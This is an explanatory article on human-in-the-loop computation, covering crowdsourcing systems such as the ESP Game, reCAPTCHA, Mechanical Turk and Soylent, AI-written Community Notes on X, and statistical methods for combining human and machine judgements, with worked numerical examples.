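# Human-in-the-loop computation and the effectiveness of human review

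## What human-in-the-loop computation is and where it came from

Human-in-the-loop computation is the study and design of systems in which people do some of the steps and machines do the others. A system belongs to the field when its result depends on at least one step that a person takes, such as labelling an image, deciding a doubtful case, reviewing a draft or correcting a figure. For example, a bank's software may hold unusual payments until a clerk clears them, or an archive's volunteers may type out the words that its scanning software could not read.

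The field draws on three lines of work. In human computation, a program calls on people, often many of them, to carry out some of its steps, much as it calls a subroutine. Machine learning relies on people to label the examples a program learns from with correct answers. Research on the operators of automated machinery, such as pilots and control-room staff, examines how people are affected when their job is to watch a machine do the work.

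### People as steps in a program

The practice is older than electronic machines. Law and von Ahn recall in *Human Computation* (2011) that a "computer" used to be a person who calculated for a living. Three astronomers worked out the path of Halley's comet in 1758. In 1938 a project to compute mathematical tables, under Arnold Lowan and Gertrude Blanch, employed more than 450 people with no skill in mathematics. Human computers often worked from a computing plan, a sheet that spelled out every operation. To reduce mistakes, some projects gave the same calculation to two people independently and had a third compare the results.

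The modern sense of the term goes back to von Ahn's Carnegie Mellon University thesis *Human computation* (2005), which defines it as "utilizing human processing power to solve problems that computers cannot yet solve". Quinn and Bederson's survey *Human Computation* (2011) compared this definition with later ones and drew two conditions from them. The problem must have the form of a computation, so that a computer might one day solve it, and the system, not the participants, must direct what people do.

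On Quinn and Bederson's reading, the second condition excludes Wikipedia because its authors choose which articles to write. It also excludes Google's PageRank algorithm, because people linked web pages for their own reasons, often before the algorithm existed. Law and von Ahn also leave out projects such as SETI@home, whose volunteers lend idle processor time but do no thinking themselves. Crowdsourcing, which openly offers the public a job that employees would otherwise do, overlaps with human computation but is not the same thing, because a human computation system can also use hired staff.

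Von Ahn had tried the idea before he finished the thesis. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004), by von Ahn and Dabbish, describes the ESP Game, in which a server pairs two strangers at random and shows them the same image. Both must type the same word. They cannot communicate, so the image is their only clue, and the word they agree on becomes a label for it. That word is then "taboo" for later pairs who see the image, which pushes them towards more specific labels. The server also compares players' network addresses so that nobody can be their own partner, and it can substitute recorded players if a large group agrees to type "a" every time.

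In four months, 13,630 people produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images, without pay. Von Ahn and Dabbish then asked 15 people to rate six labels for each of 20 images. On average, the raters would have used 5.1 of the six labels to describe the image to someone who could not see it, and judged 0.1 to be unrelated to it. Searches for ten randomly chosen labels returned only images that fitted the label. Both tests were small, and the ratings covered only images that already had more than five labels. The search test could reveal wrong labels but not missing ones, because a picture of a car that no pair had labelled "car" would not have come up.

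A second system, reCAPTCHA, used the time people spend proving to a website that they are human to transcribe scanned text. The usual test, a CAPTCHA, asked visitors to type distorted characters that programs of the time could not read. In *reCAPTCHA* (2008), von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues replaced the random characters with words from scanned books and newspapers. Two text-recognition programs first read each page, and any word that they disagreed on or that was missing from an English dictionary went to people. Each visitor saw one of these unknown words next to a control word whose correct reading was already known. If the visitor typed the control word correctly, their reading of the unknown word counted as a vote.

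A person's reading counts as one vote and a program's as half a vote, and a reading needs 2.5 votes to win. Two people can therefore settle a word if they agree with each other and with one of the programs, and three people who agree can overrule both programs. About 68% of the words needed only two people. On 24,080 words from 50 articles in the *New York Times* archive, the system got 99.1% right, compared with 83.5% for a text-recognition program alone. Much of the reduction in human work came from the initial sorting, because 99.74% of the words that the programs did not flag were already correct.

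Amazon Mechanical Turk turned the same idea into a labour market. Amazon launched it in 2005 under the tagline "Artificial Artificial Intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. Developers wrote programs that posted small tasks automatically, and people did them for money. Quinn and Bederson report that about 90% of tasks paid ten cents or less. Researchers later built whole workflows on paid crowds of this kind.

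Amazon Mechanical Turk closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026). Its workers also stopped being available through two other Amazon services, which had offered them for labelling and for human review. Amazon gave no specific reason, as TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) notes, though AI systems had by then taken over some of the simple data tasks. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that up to 46% of the workers already used AI to do the jobs. If that figure is roughly right, customers who paid for a person's judgement could not be sure they were getting it.

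reCAPTCHA had gone through a similar change earlier. Google, which by then ran the service, moved it away from typed words in 2014, and by 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 could solve CAPTCHAs. A definition that rests on what computers "cannot yet" do covers less each year. The wider notion of a human-in-the-loop system does not shrink in this way, because a person may have a step in a system even where a machine could produce an answer: to check it, for instance, or to take responsibility for it.

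### Labels for learning, and operators of machines

*The Player*, Smithsonian Magazine's profile of von Ahn, reported that researchers cared less about getting people to do dull chores than about training computers to do them. An image search could use the ESP Game's labels directly, or the labels could be used to train a machine learning program to label images.

A 2010 image-recognition contest shows the second use on a large scale. Its organisers supplied 1.2 million training images, and Law and von Ahn describe how several Mechanical Turk workers checked each one for a small payment. The winning program sorted 71.8% of the test photographs correctly into 1,000 categories, a level that machines have long since passed. reCAPTCHA needs people for every new doubtful word, but a trained program applies what it learned from the labels, including the labellers' mistakes, to cases no labeller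 saw.

The research on operators started from machinery that already worked well most of the time. Autopilots and automatic plant controls ran the equipment, while the operator watched the instruments and stepped in when something failed. In this tradition, "human in the loop" is a technical term for a simulation that includes a real person. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, has had air traffic controllers direct simulated traffic to test new automation procedures. The person's behaviour affects the result, so no two runs are quite the same. Engineers use these simulations for that reason, since a procedure that looks safe on paper may fail when a tired or distracted person has to carry it out.

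### What a person can do in such a system

The three traditions give people different jobs:

- Supplying an answer. VizWiz, a phone application from 2010, let a blind user photograph two restroom doors and ask which was the men's. A few paid workers replied.
- Labelling. Players of the ESP Game attached words to images for later use, and nothing hung on any single label.
- Deciding the cases that the machine passes on. The machine keeps what it can settle and hands over the rest, as the text-recognition programs did in reCAPTCHA. This handing over is known as deferral.
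- Reviewing output. Cyc, a system that inferred common-sense facts from text, had a companion game in which players confirmed or corrected those facts.
- Watching the whole. A control-room operator follows the state of an entire plant and intervenes when it drifts.

A reviewer, in the strict sense, is a person who sees a machine's output and may accept, change or reject it before it takes effect. Reviewers usually see the machine's answer from the start, so it can sway their judgment. People who decide a deferred case may not see the machine's answer at all. For example, the visitors who typed words for reCAPTCHA never saw the programs' guesses, so those guesses could not influence them.

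People can also be more or less closely involved in each decision, and the usual terms for this draw heavily on the debate about autonomous weapons. A person is *in* the loop if nothing happens until that person acts, as when a program drafts a radiology report that a doctor must sign before it goes out. A person *on* the loop watches a machine act by itself and can stop it, like an officer who supervises an air-defence battery and can abort an engagement. *Over* the loop has the least settled meaning. It commonly refers to someone who sets the machine's limits and reviews its results in bulk, such as a bank committee that decides how much a program may lend, reads the monthly losses and can withdraw the program. Some writers use it for a supervisor who can take over at any moment, which is close to being on the loop.

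The practical difference between these positions is what happens when the person does nothing. An inattentive doctor in the loop holds up the report, while an inattentive officer on the loop lets the engagement go ahead and an inattentive committee lets through a month of loans. Large organisations often combine these positions in several layers of oversight.

### Ground truth, and an invented service

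Measuring how well people or machines do requires a set of answers taken as correct, called the ground truth, which people usually produce too. For the newspaper test, von Ahn and colleagues had two professionals transcribe the articles. The researchers found 189 errors in the transcripts, almost as many as the 216 that reCAPTCHA made. They found them by rechecking the transcripts wherever they differed from reCAPTCHA's reading, so they would have missed any mistake that appeared in both.

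A hypothetical example makes the other basic measures easier to understand. A company's machine writes 10,000 answers a week to customers' questions, and 500 of them contain a serious error. The base rate of errors, which is how common they are before anybody checks, is therefore 5%.

The company has reviewers read every answer before it goes out. A reviewer needs 3 minutes for each, catches 80% of the errors and wrongly rejects 2% of the sound answers. A week of full review then looks like this:

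| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a serious error | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Sound answers | 190 | 9,310 | 9,500 |
| All answers | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

A reviewer can err by missing a wrong output (100 cases) or by rejecting a sound one (190 cases). A missed error reaches a customer. When a reviewer rejects a sound answer, the company loses that answer and has to spend time replacing it. Reviewers reject only one sound answer in fifty, but there are so many more sound answers than wrong ones that these mistakes make up almost a third of all rejections.

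Full review takes 500 hours a week, the working time of twelve or thirteen full-time employees, not counting the time needed to rewrite rejected answers. It reduces the share of serious errors among the answers sent out from 5% to about 1%. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this gain, because the reviewers' verdicts are right in 97.1% of cases, while accepting every answer unread would be right in 95%.

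The base rate also affects how many errors reviewers catch per hour. Suppose a better machine makes only 50 serious errors a week and the reviewers work as before. They still spend 500 hours, but they now catch 40 errors and reject 199 sound answers. Each caught error therefore takes 12.5 hours of reading, up from 1.25. This assumes that reviewers stay as alert when errors become rare, which is far from certain.

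If the machine reported its confidence in each answer, the company might be able to read fewer of them. Confidence is calibrated when it matches actual accuracy, so that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. Calibration alone is not enough, because if 95% of the 10,000 answers were right, a machine that gave every answer 95% confidence would be perfectly calibrated but would not help reviewers find the wrong ones.

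Before it hires anyone, the company thus has to decide whether people should check the machine's answers or write the difficult ones themselves and leave the routine ones unchecked. If it can pay for only 100 hours of review a week, it also has to choose which answers to check. Its reviewers can read 2,000 answers in that time. If these were chosen at random, they would contain about 100 of the 500 errors, and the reviewers would catch 80. Finally, the company has to find out whether checking helps at all, and whether real reviewers catch close to 80% of the errors when each answer they read is fluent and mostly correct.

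## Dividing a task into steps for people and machines

People playing the ESP Game or typing words for reCAPTCHA gave short answers in a few seconds. Many jobs, such as editing a report, take longer and have no single right answer. When a requester gives such a job to a crowd worker as one large task, the result is often poor.

*Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) describes an add-in for Microsoft Word that sent paragraphs to Mechanical Turk workers for shortening or proofreading. After 2,256 tasks with 8,809 workers, the researchers' rule of thumb was that about 30% of the results of open-ended tasks are poor. Some workers did as little as they could. One, given an error-filled school essay on *Of Mice and Men* to proofread, corrected a single spelling mistake. Another, asked to reword a phrase, replaced one adjective with ten in a row, which left the sentence ungrammatical.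 Others added errors, for example by calling the novel a film.

A workflow reduces these problems by splitting the job into small tasks with narrow instructions, and by having some workers check what others produce.

### Iterate and vote

TurKit, which Little, Chilton and colleagues introduced in *TurKit* (2009), is a toolkit that lets a programmer call Mechanical Turk workers as subroutines. Requesters at the time mostly posted independent tasks side by side. TurKit was meant for tasks in which workers build on or judge each other's work. To transcribe a page of bad handwriting, for example, a program could proceed like this:

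1. One worker types what they can read.
2. A second worker sees the page and the first attempt, and tries to improve it.
3. Several other workers compare the two versions and vote for the better one.
4. The winning version becomes the starting point for the next round.

A careless edit loses the vote, so it wastes some money but does no lasting damage. But voters choose between whole versions, so a version with three repairs and one new mistake can still win. People's answers cost money and may take hours to arrive, so TurKit stores each one. If a script crashes, the programmer can run it again without paying for the same work twice.

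### Find-Fix-Verify

Soylent's workflow, Find-Fix-Verify, splits the editing itself. One of the test texts was a blog post about magazine publishers and the iPad, which contained the wordy phrase "are going to have to". Its paragraph would go through three stages:

- **Find.** Up to ten workers mark phrases that could be shorter. A phrase goes forward if at least 20% of them mark it, so two workers out of ten are enough.
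- **Fix.** Up to five workers see the phrase highlighted in its paragraph and can edit only that part. One might write "must". They also vote on whether to cut the phrase altogether.
- **Verify.** Up to five workers who took no part in Fix look at the rewrites and flag those that contain errors or change the meaning. A majority vote removes the bad ones.

The author of the text then moves a slider, and the program combines the surviving rewrites to match the chosen length.

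Finding and fixing errors are separate steps because workers who can choose which error to fix tend to choose the easiest. If the program points to a specific phrase, even a worker who wants to do the minimum has to deal with it. Separating the steps also lets the program identify which rewrites are alternatives for the same phrase.

Bernstein and colleagues report these average costs for shortening a paragraph, in which workers found about two phrases:

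| Stage | Pay per task | Cost per paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Find | $0.08 | $0.55 |
| Fix | $0.05 | $0.48 |
| Verify | $0.04 | $0.38 |
| Total | | $1.41 |

The five test texts shrank to between 78% and 90% of their original length. Shortening the 272-word blog post to 83% took 158 workers and cost $4.57.

Of 126 suggested rewrites, 37 were ungrammatical. The Verify stage removed 19 of these, along with 15 that were grammatical, so the share of ungrammatical rewrites fell only from 29% to 20%. The workers did better at proofreading, catching 33 of 49 errors and fixing 29 of those. Word's checker found 15, and together the workers and Word flagged 82% of the errors. The tests show that the workflow was usable, but they were small, and without a comparison group that edited whole paragraphs for the same money, they don't show how much of the quality came from dividing the task.

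### Paying for another step only when it is worth the price

Find-Fix-Verify recruits roughly the same number of voters for an easy choice as for a doubtful one. TurKontrol, a planner that Dai, Mausam and Weld (2010) present in *Decision-Theoretic Control of Crowd-Sourced Workflows*, varies the number instead. The program cannot observe the true quality of a text, so it keeps a probability distribution over the possible qualities and updates it after every vote. As lecture slides from the University of Washington (2012) set out, the program decides at each point whether the text needs another improvement and, once it has one, whether it needs more votes. It buys a step if

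expected value after the step − value now > price of the step.

Suppose a program must choose between two versions of a text, and the better one is worth $1 more than the other. The program estimates a 60% chance that the new version is better, so it would keep that version if it stopped now. One vote from a worker who is right 75% of the time would raise its chance of choosing correctly from 60% to 75%. The vote is therefore worth up to 15 cents, and the program should buy it at Soylent's price of four cents.

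If the worker prefers the new version, the chance that it is better rises to about 82%. Even a vote against it would then lower that chance only to 60%, so one more vote could not change the choice, and a program that looks only one step ahead stops there. If the worker prefers the old version, the old version has a 67% chance of being better and a second vote is worth about 8 cents. The program decides whether to buy another improvement in the same way, except that the price includes the votes needed to check it.

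Dai and colleagues report much higher utility (quality minus cost) than fixed workflows achieve. However, their follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence for Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2011), acknowledges that the first paper had not shown this with a real crowd or explained how to obtain the numbers the planner needs. Those numbers include how often workers are right, which is hard to learn in a market of hundreds of thousands of people whose work varies greatly.

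### When language models take over steps

Crowd workers began using language models before many workflow designers had planned for them. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that Mechanical Turk workers were already doing so on their own initiative. This matters most for voting, because agreement among five voters who consult the same model is weaker evidence than agreement among five who judge independently.

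Researchers also tried openly replacing workers with models. *Power-up! What Can Generative Models Do for Human Computation Workflows?* (2023) examined where in a workflow a model could help, and observed that earlier work had mostly tested single tasks, not whole workflows. Wu and colleagues replicated crowd workflows with models in a course assignment. Their results varied widely with task complexity, according to *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025).

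*Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) adapted crowdsourcing workflows to chains of model calls, in which the output of one call becomes the input of the next. Model calls are cheap and fast, so designers can use workflows that would be impractical with people. Designers still needed more support in choosing subtasks and validating results. The experiments used models that are now old, so they provide little evidence about which steps a current model can do.

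### Community Notes: machines write and people rate

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, adds short notes to misleading posts to give context. When it began in 2021, people both wrote and rated the notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed that models should write notes too, while only people rate them. Other research has associated this kind of division of labour with better joint results. X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025.

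Users first signal that a post may need a note, for instance by requesting one. A person or a program then proposes a note, and volunteers rate it "helpful" (1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0). An algorithm fits the following model to the ratings:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

μ is the general level of ratings, and iᵤ is how generous rater *u* usually is. The factor fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint, estimated from past ratings. In practice, this viewpoint follows the political left-right divide. The factor fₙ measures how far note *n* appeals to one side. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness score, and X shows the note publicly if this score is high enough.

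For example, suppose that μ + iᵤ is 0.5 for everyone. Eighty raters with a viewpoint of +1 call a note helpful, and twenty with a viewpoint of −1 call it unhelpful. A majority vote would pass the note with 80%. The model can fit all these ratings with fₙ = 0.5 and iₙ = 0, so the note's popularity on one side does not raise iₙ. If all hundred had called it helpful, the best fit would be fₙ = 0 and iₙ = 0.5.

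The algorithm also pulls iₙ towards zero, which, as Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, holds back notes with few ratings. If the other terms stay fixed and a note's *k* ratings lie on average *m* above what they predict, the score is

iₙ = *k* × *m* / (*k* + λ),

where λ is the strength of the pull. With λ set at 5 for illustration and *m* at 0.5, five ratings give a score of 0.25 and fifty give 0.45. A good note that nobody has time to rate can therefore stay unpublished.

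From November 2025 to January 2026, Li and Bakker ran a program that wrote 1,614 Community Notes on X, and compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Only 13% of the program's notes reached helpful status, against 18% of the human ones. But X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so the program's notes often came after the human ones and received a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for the human notes. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the program's notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18, and the difference in the share reaching helpful status was not statistically significant.

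Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report on a much larger AI writer over four weeks in June 2026. It produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful, while using only 22% of the ratings. Most of its work consists of discarding candidates before they take up a volunteer's time. In its largest feed of posts:

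| Step | Posts remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts in the feed | 682,889 |
| A model predicts that a helpful note is likely enough | 116,649 |
| A language model drafts a note | 76,787 |
| The draft passes the automatic checks and goes to raters | 8,981 |
| Raters find a note helpful | 946 |

Another model withdraws a note if its early ratings, sometimes only three, suggest that it will fail. Like TurKontrol, the program abandons attempts that are unlikely to succeed, though here this saves volunteers' attention rather than money.

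People still wrote notes that the machines did not. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI writers and 30% only from people. Miller and colleagues work for SpaceXAI, which built the AI writer and trained parts of it on past ratings, so its success shows that it writes notes people rate as helpful, not that the notes are true.

### Where workflows break

A mistake in an early step limits what later steps can achieve. In Miller and colleagues' largest feed, the first filter reduced coverage of posts that had a helpful note written by a person from 73.4% to 55.8%. The later steps cannot recover the posts it removed.

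Errors also accumulate across steps. Suppose the company with 10,000 answers a week splits the work into identifying the customer's question, finding the right rule and writing the reply. If each step is right 98.3% of the time and no later step repairs an earlier mistake, about 95% of the answers are right, which leaves the same 500 errors as before. The company can look for some of these errors before the reply is written. If a reviewer needs 20 seconds per answer to check that the machine has identified the question correctly, and catches 80% of the 170 mistakes made in that step, the check takes about 56 hours a week and catches 136 errors. That is about 25 minutes for each error caught, compared with 75 minutes when reviewers read the finished answers, but the check doesn't catch mistakes made in the other two steps.

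Some steps go wrong because the worker sees too little of the whole. In one of Soylent's technical texts, a sentence had a main phrase and a matching explanation in brackets. One worker cut the phrase and another cut the explanation, so the two no longer matched, though either cut might have been fine alone. Workers also missed an error in another text, which used "GUI" (graphical user interface) where the author meant the plural, because they did not know the term.

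Language models can misread the situation around a text even when they have all of it. In Li and Bakker's test, when raters found fault with a note, they marked it as unnecessary in 36.6% of cases if a machine had written it and 25.7% if a person had. Often the machine had taken a joke or an opinion literally and corrected it, so its note could be factually right even though none was needed.

Coordinating workers also takes time. Soylent's workers needed a median of 118 seconds in total to shorten a paragraph, but the program waited 18.5 minutes for them to accept the tasks. By 2015, methods such as paying people to stand by had made it possible to recruit a worker in seconds, as Kittur (2015) notes in *Corralling Crowd Power*. Volunteers are harder to recruit this quickly.

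In X's Collaborative Notes, introduced in February 2026, a language model drafts a note, people rate it and suggest changes, and the model revises it. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) examined 19,146 versions of these notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. The last versions scored higher than the first, although some of that rise may be chance, since notes with poor ratings are the most likely to be revised. Yet only 1.8% reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI writers and 9.0% of notes by people.

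Part of the gap may come from the posts, because 76.5% of those with a collaborative note had no other kind of note. But collaborative notes also had fewer raters, with a median of five, counting everyone who rated any version, compared with 12 for AI notes and 23 for human ones. X treats each revision as a new note, so each version has to collect its own ratings from the start, and only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second. In TurKit's scheme, voters compare the old text directly with the new one. De and colleagues suggest carrying earlier ratings forward and using the people who rated both versions to estimate how the other raters' opinions would have changed.

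People can also try to distort a step that relies on open participation. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that reached helpful status about three hours after it was proposed. The person whose post it corrected then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later it lost its helpful status. The timing does not prove that the appeal caused the change. Researchers at the Tow Center found at least twenty other appeals of this kind.

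## Combining several judgements into one answer

When several people or machines judge the same case, the system needs a rule for combining their judgements into one answer, a step called aggregation. Community Notes fits a statistical model to its ratings, while reCAPTCHA and Soylent counted votes.

### Majority voting

Suppose three judges answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 80% of the time. The majority is right in two situations:

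- All three judges are right. The probability is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512.
- Exactly two are right. For any given pair the probability is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and there are three possible pairs, which makes 0.384.

Together that is 0.896, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With an odd number *M* of judges who are each right with probability *p*, the general formula is

P(majority right) = Σ (*M* choose *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ᴹ⁻ᵏ,

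where the sum runs over every *k* greater than *M*/2. Five judges reach 94.2%. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 covers this situation. As *Bridging Dependence* (2026) sets out, the majority's chance of being right rises with the number of voters, provided that they are independent and reliable. If each judge is right less than half the time, voting makes things worse. Three judges who are each right 40% of the time reach only 35.2% together.

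The size of the majority matters too. If the winning side is ahead by *d* votes, it is right with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵈ), according to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026). A unanimous answer from the three judges above is right 98.5% of the time, but a two-to-one answer is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

For the company with 10,000 answers a week, a majority is only one of several possible rules. One reviewer catches 80% of the 500 serious errors and wrongly rejects 2% of the 9,500 sound answers. If reviewers make their mistakes independently, adding more of them gives these results:

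| Rule for rejecting an answer | Errors caught | Sound answers rejected | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer objects | 400 | 190 | 500 |
| Two reviewers read, both must object | 320 | 4 | 1,000 |
| Two reviewers read, either may object | 480 | 376 | 1,000 |
| Three reviewers read, the majority decides | 448 | 11 | 1,500 |

The company can get the last result with much less work, about 1,027 hours, if a third reviewer reads only the 532 or so answers on which the first two disagree. The best rule depends on how harmful it is to miss an error compared with throwing away a sound answer.

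### When judges make the same mistakes

All these figures depend on independence. Take 1,000 cases and three judges who are each wrong on 200 of them. The majority's score depends entirely on how those errors overlap:

| Overlap of the errors | Cases the majority gets right |
|---|---|
| No two judges are wrong on the same case | 1,000 |
| The errors are independent | 896 |
| All three are wrong on the same 200 cases | 800 |
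| Errors always come in pairs | 700 |

In the last row, the judges make 600 individual errors, with two judges wrong on each of 300 cases. Those two outvote the judge who was right, so the majority is wrong more often than any single judge.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures the overlap with a formula from survey statistics. If *k* judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, they are worth about

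*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

independent votes. Three judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5 votes. However many judges join, the total can't exceed 1/φ, which here is two.

Real systems often lose most of the gain from combining judgements because the judges make the same errors. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three automatic classifiers that pick out members of the public among the speakers at city council meetings. Individually, they were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. Independent classifiers with the same accuracies would have reached about 94%. The paper calls the result consistent with weak correlation, but the majority vote beat the best classifier by only one point, when independence would have given more than seven. This suggests that the classifiers shared many of their errors.

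### Dawid-Skene: estimating who is reliable

A majority vote gives a careful judge and a careless one the same weight. Knowing the right answers would make it easy to score the judges and weight them accordingly, and knowing the judges' error rates would make it easy to work out the most likely answers, but at the start neither is known. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses this problem for patient records, where several doctors may take a history and nobody has the true answer. Its method alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the error rates.

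1. **Guess the answers.** For each case *q* and each possible answer *c*, set a probability T(*q*, *c*). The majority vote can serve as the first guess.
2. **Estimate each judge's errors.** Let π(*a*, *c*, *l*) be the probability that judge *a* gives the label *l* when the truth is *c*. To estimate it, add up T(*q*, *c*) over the cases that the judge labelled *l*, and divide by the sum of T(*q*, *c*) over all the cases that the judge labelled. Also estimate how common each answer is: p(*c*) = Σ T(*q*, *c*) / *Q*, where *Q* is the number of cases.
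3. **Reweight the answers.** For each case, multiply p(*c*) by π(*a*, *c*, *l*) for every judge *a*, using the label *l* that the judge actually gave. Divide by the total over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The result is the new T(*q*, *c*).
4. **Repeat** steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose judges A, B and C answer 200 yes-or-no questions. All three agree on 90. C disagrees with the other two on 42, B on another 42, and A on the remaining 26. In each group, yes and no are equally common.

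If the majority is always right, A is right in 174 cases (87%), and B and C in 158 each (79%). When A says yes to a question and B and C say no, the weight for yes is 0.5 × 0.87 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.019, and the weight for no is 0.5 × 0.13 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.041. The probability of yes is therefore 32%. No is still more likely, but it is no longer certain, so the next estimate of B's and C's accuracy is lower.

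| Round | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B and C | Chance that A is right when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 79% | 32% |
| 2 | 85% | 74% | 41% |
| 3 | 85% | 73% | 45% |
| 7 | 87% | 71% | 51% |
| End | 90% | 70% | 62% |

In the seventh round the method starts choosing A's answer over the majority's. It rates A as the best judge only because A agrees with B and with C more often than B and C agree with each other. If the final estimates are correct, the method gets 90% of the answers right, compared with 86.8% for a majority vote.

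Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". *Fast Dawid-Skene* (Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian, 2018) describes a quicker version that settles on one answer per case after every round. It ran up to 7.84 times faster on standard datasets, with similar accuracy. In the example above, though, it would stop after the first round without detecting that A is more accurate, because a chance of 32% rounds down to zero and the majority's answers stay the same.

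The full method can also handle judges who make one kind of mistake more than another. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) work through a case in which two annotators choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2. Category 2 is four times as common, and the first two annotators often choose 1 when the truth is 2, so the probability of category 1 is only 11% even though the majority chose it. An annotator who says "1" nine times in ten whatever the truth has no effect on the result. One who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, since the method can learn to reverse the answers. But if there are too many such annotators, the method can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

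Shared errors are a more common danger. The method estimates each judge's reliability from how much they agree with the others, so judges who make the same mistakes look more reliable than they are. It then counts their agreement as several independent pieces of evidence when it may be only one.

This may partly explain why Dawid-Skene's probabilities tend to be too high. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, compared stated confidence with actual accuracy on 39 datasets labelled by people. Dawid-Skene was overconfident, while majority voting, with the share of votes used as its confidence, was underconfident. When the three judges who are each right 80% of the time split two to one, for example, the share is 67%, but the majority answer is right 80% of the time. Singer and colleagues improved calibration by averaging the two methods' probabilities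 and then rescaling them with a number fitted to cases with known answers. A company that wants to send only doubtful cases to a second reviewer would need a correction of this kind, because relying on either method's uncorrected confidence could send too many or too few.

### Combining a machine's probability with a person's answer

With one person and one machine, voting is no help, since any disagreement is a tie. But the machine can often give a probability as well as an answer. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, combine that probability with the person's record of errors. If the machine gives answer *j* a calibrated probability m(*j*), and the person chooses *i*, then

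P(*j* is right) = φ(*i*, *j*) × m(*j*) / Σ φ(*i*, *k*) × m(*k*),

where φ(*i*, *j*) is how often the person says *i* when the truth is *j*, and the sum runs over all possible answers *k*.

Suppose a machine gives a 70% probability that the answer is yes, and a person then says no. This person says yes in 80% of cases where the right answer is yes and in 10% of cases where it is no. Out of 100 cases that the machine puts at 70%, the right answer is yes in 70 and no in 30. The person would say no to 14 of the 70 and 27 of the 30, so the combined probability of yes is 14/41, or about 34%. If the person had said yes, it would have been about 95%. The person's no outweighs the machine's estimate because a no is 4.5 times as likely when the right answer is no (90% against 20%), while the machine's 70% makes yes only about 2.3 times as likely as no. Yes would still be the more likely answer only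 if the machine's probability were above about 82%.

The machine's probability has to be calibrated first. Kerrigan and colleagues give the example of a distorted photograph of a bear, which a person took for a dog. The classifier's raw probability for "bear" was 86%. Calibration lowered it to 78%, and the combination with the person's answer gave 74%, so the correct label still won. Across two sets of images, the combinations made fewer errors than either partner:

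| Images | Person's error rate | Classifier's error rate | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H (small photographs) | 4.62% | 6.10% | 2.85% |
| ImageNet-16H (distorted photographs) | 9.99% | 11.1% | 6.62% |

Kerrigan and colleagues could fit their method with ten cases whose answers were known. A variant that extends Dawid-Skene needed no known answers, but it needed more human labels. When the researchers used only the machine's labels, without its probabilities, the combination gave no benefit on CIFAR-10H. The gain therefore came largely from using the machine's confidence in each case. Both tests used image classification, and the researchers do not claim that other tasks would show the same gain.

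### Why the person must answer first

The formula multiplies the two pieces of evidence, which assumes they are independent given the true answer. If the person sees the machine's answer before giving their own, they may partly repeat it, and the formula then counts the same evidence twice.

Suppose the person in the example sees that the machine's answer is yes, and half the time goes along with it without judging the case. They now say yes to 63 of the 70 true cases and 16.5 of the 30 false ones. A yes from both now means a 79% chance that the answer is yes, but the formula still gives 95% because it uses the person's old error rates. A no means the same as before, because the person says no only after judging the case themselves. A system that uses the formula should therefore record the person's answer before showing them the machine's. Someone who reviews a finished draft can't work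 in this order, so their approval is weaker evidence than an independent judgement.

Independence can also fail when the person and the model answer separately, because the same cases may be hard for both. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that the combined probability becomes less well calibrated as the model approaches the best possible classifier, because its predictions then overlap more with what the person knows. Their experiments on ImageNet-16H agree with the proof. The combined probabilities are therefore least reliable when the model is very good, although the answers may still be accurate.

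### When a combination can beat its members

A rule for choosing between a person's answer and a machine's can do better than the machine alone only if the person is right on some cases that the machine gets wrong. Even then, the rule needs some sign of which answer to believe, such as a difference in confidence.

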